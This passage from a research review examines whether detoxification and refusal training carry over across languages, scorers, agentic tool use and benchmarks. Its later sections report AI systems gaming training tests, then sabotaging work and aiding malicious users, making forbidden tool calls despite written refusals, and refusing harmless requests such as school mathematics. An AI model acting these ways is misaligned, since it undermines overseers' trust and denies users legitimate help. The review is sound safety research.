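Researchers still use these prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports results on a "challenging" subset of 1,199 of them, which is very different from ordinary use. Larger collections now exist in other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists one with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages and another, RTP-LX, that adapts the original prompts to 28.

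### Training in English, testing in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models only on English text and found large gains in other languages. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of continuations. For a prompt x with a non-toxic continuation y⁺ and a toxic one y⁻, training minimises

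$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability a model gives to a continuation, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The quantity falls as the new model shifts probability from the toxic continuation to the non-toxic one, relative to the old model.

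The researchers trained on 24,576 English pairs and tested on about 1,000 RTP-LX prompts in each of the 17 languages that Perspective could score. The table shows the average toxicity probability across those languages.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Before | After | Gain | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 42.9 points | 92% |
| BLOOM (1.7) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 39.3 points | 86% |
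| BLOOM (7.1) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 34.7 points | 71% |
| Llama 2 (7) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 34.1 points | 61% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 44.1 points | 69% |
| Aya-23 (8) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 33.6 points | 59% |

The four larger models stayed more toxic, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their parameters. All six models wrote less fluently afterwards. Many RTP-LX prompts are translations from English, so the averages are weak evidence about insults specific to one culture. Li and colleagues did not analyse those insults separately.

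### Why English training worked elsewhere

To explain the result, the researchers examined mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text so far and, when active, makes certain next words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal activity. They then selected the 100 neurons whose output pointed most strongly in the classifier's toxic direction, and found that 36 of them were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

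Some of these neurons were multilingual, including one that promoted words for sex in several languages. Turning down all 36, of the model's 196,608 neurons, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four made the model continue "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After the English training, the 36 neurons were less active in every language.

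If this account is right, it is a better reason to expect a gain in an eighteenth language than the high average over the first 17 is. The average would support a prediction only if the 17 were something like a random sample of languages, but they are the ones that Perspective covers. A developer who knows the mechanism can check whether toxic prompts in the new language activate the same neurons. This check doesn't require running the changed model in that language, so it avoids the extrapolator's circle. Similarly, in the aflatoxin case, researchers needed to compare species only at the bottleneck.

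Knowing the mechanism can also help predict where the gain will be smaller. Li and colleagues reasoned that English training should help most in languages that the model represents similarly to English. They measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, which tests how often a sentence's English translation is its closest match in the model's internal representation. Across languages, retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity, accounting for about half the variation. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French benefited most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least, and they also had the least text in mGPT's training data.

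The scorer may explain part of that pattern. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If Perspective misses most toxic Hindi both before and after training, the measured gain in Hindi will be small even if the training worked well.

### How far the mechanism holds up

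Turning neurons down by hand shows that they can make text toxic, but not that preference training works by turning them down. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four other models, using English prompts. They set the 256 most toxic-leaning neurons in each original model to their post-training levels. In Llama 3.1, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while the full training lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, the toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of training's effect. The rest came from small shifts in a very large number of neurons.

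So the 36 neurons are probably not a bottleneck, and finding them active in a new language would be weaker evidence than it first appears. A model could still represent toxic meaning in a way that several languages share.

The retrieval measure has also held up only partly. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) repeated the English training on four newer chat models. Toxicity fell in all four, in English and on average in the other languages. But a similar measure of closeness to English predicted the benefit only for Gemma 2 and its base version, and for Aya Expanse the relationship was reversed. The amount of text a language has in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was a better predictor, with a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 for every model except the two Aya ones.

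As toxicity fell, the two Aya models became less fluent, and Llama 3.1 more often replied in the wrong language. In one example, Llama continued a German prompt inoffensively, but in English. The researchers scored only continuations in the prompt's language, and having fewer to score lowers the expected maximum toxicity even if the continuations are no less toxic. This can't fully explain the reductions, because toxicity also fell in the Aya models, which kept to the prompt's language as well as before.

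### A different training method can reverse the sign

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate non-toxic text without seeing toxic text to avoid. This made the models more toxic, even when the non-toxic text came from the same pairs that had reduced toxicity in preference training. Knowing that a model was trained on non-toxic English is therefore not enough to tell whether its toxicity fell or rose.

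Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, found mixed results with the same kind of fine-tuning. They trained Aya Expanse on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language at a time, then had it complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Before training, its completions averaged 23 on a 100-point toxicity scale. The averages in the last column come from their published results for each language pair.

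| Training language | Gain in that language | Average gain in the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16.2 | 9.4 |
| German | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| Russian | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Arabic | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| English | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Hindi | −12.7 | −9.0 |

Training on English failed to reduce toxicity in English itself, so the English row does not show a failure of transfer. In all six rows, the average change in the other languages has the same sign as the change in the training language. Results for individual language pairs were less predictable. For example, training on Arabic lowered toxicity in Spanish by 9 points but raised it in Russian by 5.

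### Other outcomes and other prompts

Reducing toxic continuations doesn't necessarily make a model safer on harmful requests, which it should usually refuse. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found that refusals transferred little from English to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests, from correlational evidence, that this may be because harmful prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the model's internal representation of safety in English.

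Better evidence comes from an attempt to change the connection. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training that targets the internal pathways languages share. In lower-resource languages, the share of harmful requests that got through on one benchmark fell from 50% to 11% in one case and from 38% to 6% in another. Shared pathways can also spread damage. Dan and colleagues describe work by Poppi and co-authors in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language undid a model's safety training in others.

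A developer with one target language may do better to train in that language than to rely on transfer from another. The 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a project that trained a model directly for Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and cut toxicity by 99%. Neplenbroek and colleagues also recommend training in the target language, especially if the model's earlier training included little text in it.

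There is less evidence on new prompts within English. *CausalDetox* (2026) took a correction learned on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and applied it to prompts from another dataset, Implicit Hate. Toxicity fell there as well, but both datasets concern hostility towards groups, so this tests a fairly small change in prompts.

### Human raters and the classifier

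All these results depend on automatic scores, which don't always match human judgment. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents themselves, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, they agreed with it 80% of the time.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined how detoxification affects this agreement. They removed toxic documents from a model's training data, steered the model while it wrote, and filtered its output. With all three methods combined, toxicity probability fell from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on the others. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version of the model.

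The methods lowered average human toxicity ratings, broadly in line with Perspective's scores. But among continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest interventions most were false positives. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

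As with hate speech detectors on ordinary tweets, a larger share of flags are false alarms when toxic text is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. If training replaces 90% of the toxic continuations with harmless ones, the classifier will flag about 8 toxic continuations and 22 harmless ones. Flags fall by 70% while toxicity falls by 90%, so here the score understates the gain. Lowering the score further from this point will mainly remove harmless text.

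The score can also overstate a gain if training teaches a model to avoid whatever the scoring classifier marks as toxic, because the model then gets a good score for learning the classifier's mistakes too. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the result, although they filtered the model's output with a separate classifier. Such overlap is common. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

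### The cost to minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied how detoxification affects harmless text. They applied four methods to a version of GPT-2 and, for three of them, measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

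Detoxification also raised perplexity more on tweets in African-American English than on their white-aligned equivalents, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. Perplexity on the African-American English tweets was about three times that on the white-aligned tweets before detoxification, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting of another method, GeDi.

Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original model. They found less toxicity with every method, but also worse writing, particularly after prompts in African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject after those prompts.

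Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data that all four methods use. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A model trained to avoid text labelled toxic therefore also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities.

Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of harm in their filtered models. Before filtering, their model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, but filtering worsened its predictions most for this group. Toxicity still fell for prompts in African-American English, where the average human rating dropped from 0.11 to 0.02. For white-aligned English it dropped from 0.10 to 0.04, and the difference between the two drops was well within the margin of error. Perspective, however, scored continuations of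 the African-American English prompts as more toxic than those of the white-aligned prompts both before and after filtering.

For these users, the model became less toxic but may not have become better overall. A toxicity benchmark cannot show whether it did, because a continuation that drops the subject scores as well as one that answers politely. Dan and colleagues still list the suppression of dialect and identity-related language among the field's open problems.

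### When the scorer changes

The same text can get a different Perspective score later, because Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time, often without telling users. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

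This matters most when researchers compare a new model's score with an old model's published one. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations months later and got 23.6%. An equally toxic method scored on the later date would have appeared to beat UDDIA by almost 10 points.

HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models as they appear, had this problem within six months of its launch. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models, the toxicity scores of 13 models changed, causing 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

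Scoring both models on the same day removes the spurious gain, but the size of the real gain can still depend on the day chosen. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored detoxification methods, UDDIA scored as more toxic relative to the others than it had when published, and further training on non-toxic text scored as less toxic.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers compare other classifiers with Perspective, but the archive can't include text that future models write. To compare a 2027 model with one from 2024, a developer will need to score both with a different classifier, using the older model's saved continuations or generating new ones from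 it. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's own labelled comments, so switching to it would change the scorer without providing a fully independent check.

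## Refusal training on reworded, harmless and agentic requests

Detoxification changes how a model continues a text. Refusal training changes whether a chatbot does what a user asks. In its simplest form, the developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and trains the model to give those refusals. A model trained on refusals alone may refuse everything, so the developer usually adds harmless requests with helpful answers. Training then minimises

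$$\alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) \; + \; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless } x} \ell(x, \text{helpful answer})$$

The loss ℓ is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmful requests count.

This formula only rewards the model for refusing the first set of requests and answering the second, whether it tells them apart by harm or by some other feature. If every harmful request in the training data asks for step-by-step instructions and no harmless one does, the model could fit the data perfectly either by refusing harmful requests or by refusing all requests for step-by-step instructions.

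| Request | Rule 1: refuse harm | Rule 2: refuse requests for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asks for steps (in training data) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, does not ask for steps (in training data) | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, does not ask for steps | Refuses | Answers as before |
| Harmless, asks for steps | Answers | Refuses |

If the old model gave unsafe answers to 60% of harmful requests however people worded them, both rules produce a gain of 60 points on a benchmark that resembles the training data. On a benchmark where only 40% of harmful requests ask for steps, the first rule still gains 60 points, but the second gains 0.4 × 60 = 24. The second rule also makes the model refuse recipes. Testing on more prompts like those in the training data could not reveal which rule the model had learned, but testing on prompts from the last two rows could. A real model probably learns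 a mixture of the two. Rewording a refused request often gets an answer, which suggests that refusals depend partly on wording.

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the second kind of rule by testing models on harmless requests. They call what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed a "refusal trigger". For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to retrieve documents from the cabinet legally. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these triggers, then reworded each one at three increasing distances from the original.

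An "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, which seldom refuses anything, refused about 4% of the triggers before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Adding harmless examples with a weight of 0.8 (α = 0.2) lowered this only to 71%. The refusal rate was 45% for the most distant rewordings, which drop several details of the original request. Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful training data, although none of these requests was harmful.

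If triggers cause over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), then training on harmless examples that contain the triggers should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 harmless general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. They used three training methods. The first was the supervised training in the formula. The second was the same, except that each refusal in the training data began with a few words of agreement, so that the model would learn to refuse even after starting to comply. The third was reinforcement learning, in which an automatic rule scores the model's own answers.

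The table shows results for Llama 3 with two of these methods. The first two rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, and the other rows give the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

| Test set | Before training | Supervised, general examples | Supervised, trigger examples | Reinforcement, general examples | Reinforcement, trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
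| SorryBench (harmful) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| Koala (ordinary dialogue) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OR-Bench, hard set (harmless but sounds harmful) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |

Supervised training with general examples and reinforcement learning with general examples (the second and fourth columns of results) look almost identical on the harmful test sets alone.

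The model answers few harmful requests after either method, but the supervised version refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, while the reinforcement learning version refuses none.

The trigger examples reduced over-refusal with both methods but also reduced safety somewhat. The third method, which Xue and colleagues tested on Llama 2, showed the same trade-off. Triggers can't be the whole explanation, because a mathematics problem has little in common with a request to steal documents. The 96% looks more like a general tendency to refuse that this training recipe produced. The scorer also only searches for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it counts a refusal worded differently as an unsafe answer.

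### When a gain is a net loss

The safety gain does not measure over-refusal. A refusal never counts as unsafe, so a model that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of zero. That may be acceptable if the target population consists only of people making harmful requests. But a school or a bank has mostly ordinary users, who are worse off when the model needlessly refuses their requests.

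Suppose 1% of requests in use are harmful. This share is an assumption, as is treating SorryBench as typical of the harmful requests and Koala of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are then harmful and 9,900 harmless, and training Llama 3 has these effects:

| Training | Fewer harmful requests answered | More harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, general examples | 84 | 5,170 |
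| Supervised, trigger examples | 78 | 1,595 |
| Reinforcement, general examples | 77 | 165 |
| Reinforcement, trigger examples | 60 | −55 |

Suppose one harmful answer is as bad as 50 needless refusals. The version with the largest safety gain prevents 84 harmful answers, equivalent to 84 × 50 = 4,200 needless refusals, but adds 5,170, a net loss of 970. The other three versions are net improvements. A developer who looked only at SorryBench would choose the version with the largest gain, even though it is the only one with a net loss.

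In general, the break-even point is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,R}{\pi\,G}$$

where π is the harmful share of requests, G is the safety gain and R is the rise in the refusal rate on harmless requests. Training is worthwhile if one harmful answer is worse than this number of needless refusals. For the first version the figure is about 61. If 10% of requests were harmful, it would be under 6. The severity of the harm matters just as much, since help with a weapon capable of mass killing could outweigh any number of refused recipes, while help with a school prank could not.

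The right set of harmless requests to test also depends on the target. A model trained by reinforcement learning with general examples appears to refuse little in ordinary dialogue, but it refuses 98% of the harmless requests in the hard OR-Bench set. Nurses who ask about overdoses would be refused much more often than the table suggests.

### From written refusals to tool calls

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by searching the web, changing a record or sending money. Refusal training mostly teaches a model what to write, but a model that writes a refusal can still make the tool call.

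Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models tools and asked for forbidden actions, such as exporting patient records. In some runs, the model made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised.

To compare chat with tool use directly, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of the same requests. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B each refused about 75% of the harmful ones in chat. When the same models had tools, 52% of the requests that Qwen had refused led to an unsafe call, compared with 23% for Llama. Two models with the same refusal rate in chat can therefore differ greatly as agents. (The tool versions also named particular tools, so part of the difference may come from wording.)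 The problem extends to models that accept images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* reports that

 every model tested failed to refuse more often when it used tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Even the model that refused most reliably without tools, Claude Opus 4.6, went from 13.6% to 18.1% in this 2026 study.

These comparisons are of unsafe rates, and a gain from training could still carry over. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained seven small open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with answers. The training data contained no tool calls. They then gave each model a web-page reader and 296 other harmful requests.

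The training clearly carried over to tool use in three models. Tool calls for harmful requests fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and the models still used the tool for at least 94% of harmless requests. Results for the other four were unclear because one also used the tool less for harmless requests, two stopped using it for them, and one produced garbled calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so this is a pilot. They also measured only tool calls, which can miss harmful responses. Before any training, one of the seven models seldom called the tool but answered most of the harmful requests from memory.

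One reason refusal training transfers only partly may be that writing a refusal and withholding a tool call share only some internal mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in each of five models. This activity was weaker in four of the models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

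### Misbehaviour that chat training did not remove

The best-known gap between chat and agentic tasks concerns a model's own misconduct rather than its answers to harmful requests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. Some of these tasks allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests. Models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

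In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. Someone who tested only in chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had eliminated the misbehaviour.

The two sets of tests differ in at least two ways. In the agentic tests, the model carries out a task instead of answering a question, and the tests look more like the programming tasks on which it learned to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues isolated the effect of resemblance by asking the same questions in different forms. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and programming answers with hidden security flaws. When the flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful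 or hostile to people. This rose to 22% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a computer program. In another experiment, they trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes for other dishes. Its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned 9% of the time, compared with 0% for someone bored on a road trip.

Safety training that followed the bad data worked better. After 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour, the misalignment rate was 0.4% even in the program format, but that was still about ten times the rate without that format. So resemblance to the bad training data is a moderator whose effect can be large or small.

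MacDiarmid and co-authors found three remedies that worked, as Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarise them:

- Preventing the reward hacking in the first place.
- Using more diverse safety training.
- "Inoculation prompting", in which the instructions during training say that the hack is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with bad intentions.

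Diverse training widens the source population, so less of the target lies outside it. Inoculation cut the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. In smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, however, inoculated models behaved well by default but misbehaved when given instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt, sometimes even instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model learned from answers it had written itself, which is closer to Anthropic's method.

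How often reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour is also uncertain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but their other misbehaviour varied widely between models and tests. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on a wider range of programming tasks and found almost no misbehaviour beyond the cheating. Both experiments concern how the problem arises, and neither contradicts the finding about what remained after chat training.

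### Other kinds of task

Refusals can also fail to carry over when a task involves no tools. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) presented 1,442 harmful requests to 13 models in several forms. In one, the model received only the request; in another, it had to choose the better of two answers, one harmful and one a refusal; and in a third, it had to judge whether a given answer was safe.

| Model | Direct request | Choice of two answers | Safety judgement |
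|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 8.2% | 31.7% |

The figures are failure rates. All 13 models failed on fewer than 3% of direct requests, so their rates barely differed on that test, but they differed widely on the other two. Llama 3 did worse than random guessing when choosing between two answers. Mou and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly uses direct requests, and that a longer prompt draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.

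Some of these failures are more serious than others. Picking the wrong answer from a pair gives a user no new information, though it matters if a company uses the model to moderate content. Almost half of Llama 2 13B's errors on this task were refusals to choose. The models are now old, but the comparison still shows that a near-perfect score on direct requests may not carry over to other tasks that call for the same judgement.

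### Other languages

Refusal rates in English don't reliably predict refusal rates in other languages, which can be higher or lower. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 gave no unsafe answers in English but averaged 13.7% across the translations. Llama 3.3's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13% in English to 5.3% in the translations, and Qwen3.5's was at most 0.5% in both. Models can comply far more often in languages with little text online. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that an older Qwen model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 87.9% in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia.

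Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) provide the best evidence for the gain itself in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two sizes of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to remove refusals, and trained both on 2,889 English examples with the same preference method that reduced toxicity across languages. They tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table shows unsafe rates before and after training, with the gain in points.

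| Test language | 8B: before → after | 8B: gain | 70B: before → after | 70B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% → 0.9% | 73.8 | 81.1% → 0.1% | 81.1 |
| German | 26.2% → 1.7% | 24.5 | 49.8% → 1.4% | 48.4 |
| Polish | 79.0% → 2.0% | 76.9 | 88.9% → 2.1% | 86.8 |
| Slovenian | 58.2% → 2.1% | 56.1 | 73.3% → 19.8% | 53.5 |
| Latvian | 53.9% → 6.2% | 47.7 | 57.3% → 7.5% | 49.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 59.4% → 2.5% | 56.9 | 67.9% → 5.1% | 62.8 |

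The training helped in every language. The gain in German is small in percentage points only because the unsafe rate was already low, and training still cut the smaller model's rate by 94%. In Slovenian, however, training removed only 73% of the larger model's unsafe answers, leaving a rate of almost 20%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. The larger model's results fit this conclusion, with an average unsafe rate of 0.5% after training in all 12 languages and 5.1% after training in English alone. But the smaller model did slightly better with English alone, at 2.5% against 3.5%. Transfer is also easier in this test because the training and test requests cover the same categories of crime in the same writing styles and differ in little except language. The original models could already refuse in these languages, so the English examples may partly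 have restored an existing ability.

Such transfer happens for much the same reason as with toxicity: a model represents requests in different languages in partly shared ways. How much they share seems to depend on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, safety training only in languages with plentiful text left Gemma 2 with an unsafe rate of 1.2% on one multilingual benchmark. Qwen3's rate was 5.9% on the same benchmark and 23.4% on another.

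Over-refusal can spread across languages as well. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two versions of Apertus, a small open model. From the older version to version 1.5, the unsafe rate on HarmBench fell by 8.5 points in English and by an average of 8.2 points in translation. Across the same languages, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 25%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of those requests were arguably not harmless. But both versions were tested on the same requests, so doubtful labels alone are unlikely to explain the rise.

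## Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

The most direct way to test whether a safety gain carries over is to run the old and new versions of a model on many benchmarks. Researchers have more often compared how different benchmarks rank a set of existing models. These studies give only indirect evidence about whether a gain carries over, because they compare different models rather than two versions of the same one.

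### Rankings and gains

Suppose three developers give their models the same refusal training and report these made-up unsafe rates.

| | Benchmark A, before → after | Benchmark B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% → 20% | 20% → 10% |
| Model 2 | 30% → 15% | 30% → 15% |
| Model 3 | 20% → 10% | 40% → 20% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, before and after the training, yet the training halves every model's unsafe rate on both. Two benchmarks could also rank the models identically while the training lowers the unsafe rate on only one.

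Low agreement between benchmarks is still a reason to doubt that a new version's lead over the old one will carry over, because the two versions are two models, and benchmarks with low agreement often rank two models in opposite orders. When scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.8 between two benchmarks means that the safer of two randomly chosen models on one is also safer on the other about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 this falls to about 60%, and with no correlation to 50%. The order may hold more often for two versions of one model, since they share almost everything except the training, or less often if the developer designed the training around one benchmark's prompts.

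### Five sets of prompts, five scorers

A benchmark combines prompts with a scorer, and two benchmarks can disagree because of either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two using five benchmarks whose creators had all based their harm categories on AI providers' usage policies. They collected one answer to every prompt from each of 13 open models and graded all the answers with all five scorers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were widely used chat models, three were versions edited to remove refusals, and six were other fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine.

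The table shows the unsafe rate on one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, under each scorer. The answers are the same in every row.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | 29% |
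| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates close to 100% on the other four sets of prompts. With that scorer, a developer who trained a model to give vague answers instead of detailed ones would see almost no gain. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the scorer out when they compared models.

For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much the unsafe rate varied across scorers with the prompts fixed, and across prompts with the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompts. Scorers caused more variation than prompts in 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.05. They call this suggestive, which seems right given that there were only 13 models and several were related.

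The effect of changing the scorer also depends on the prompts. It was largest on HarmEval, which used the Perspective classifier to pick prompts with toxic wording. It was about half as large on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which looked for requests with specific answers. Many of the disputed answers were borderline. For example, when a prompt asked how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step detail.

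A scorer that raised every model's unsafe rate equally would change all these figures but leave the gains unchanged. It would also leave the models' rankings unchanged, yet the rankings differed between combinations of prompts and scorer. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every combination, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. The order of the models between them was much less stable, and one finance model ranged across nine of the 13 places. Large differences in safety therefore held when the prompts and scorer changed, but small ones often did not. Restoring refusals to a model that had lost them, as Krasnodębska and colleagues did across languages, should produce a large difference. The difference between one commercial release and the next is probably smaller.

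### Agreement on one kind of harm

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for whether scores measure what their names suggest. Scores for the same trait from two different methods should agree more than scores for two different traits from the same method. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the test with kinds of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. The figures are average rank correlations between orderings of the models.

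| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
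| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With only 13 models, neither those small margins nor the narrow failures in the next three rows are meaningful. The left-hand column alone is more informative. It shows that different benchmarks rank the models similarly in six categories, with correlations around 0.8, but hardly agree on the ranking in the last three, even though they use matching names for the harm.

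The high correlations partly reflect the choice of models. Any benchmark separates models that refuse from models that don't, so including both kinds raises the correlation in every category. The correlations would probably be lower among models that all refuse most harmful requests.

### Multiple choice, open questions and scaffolds

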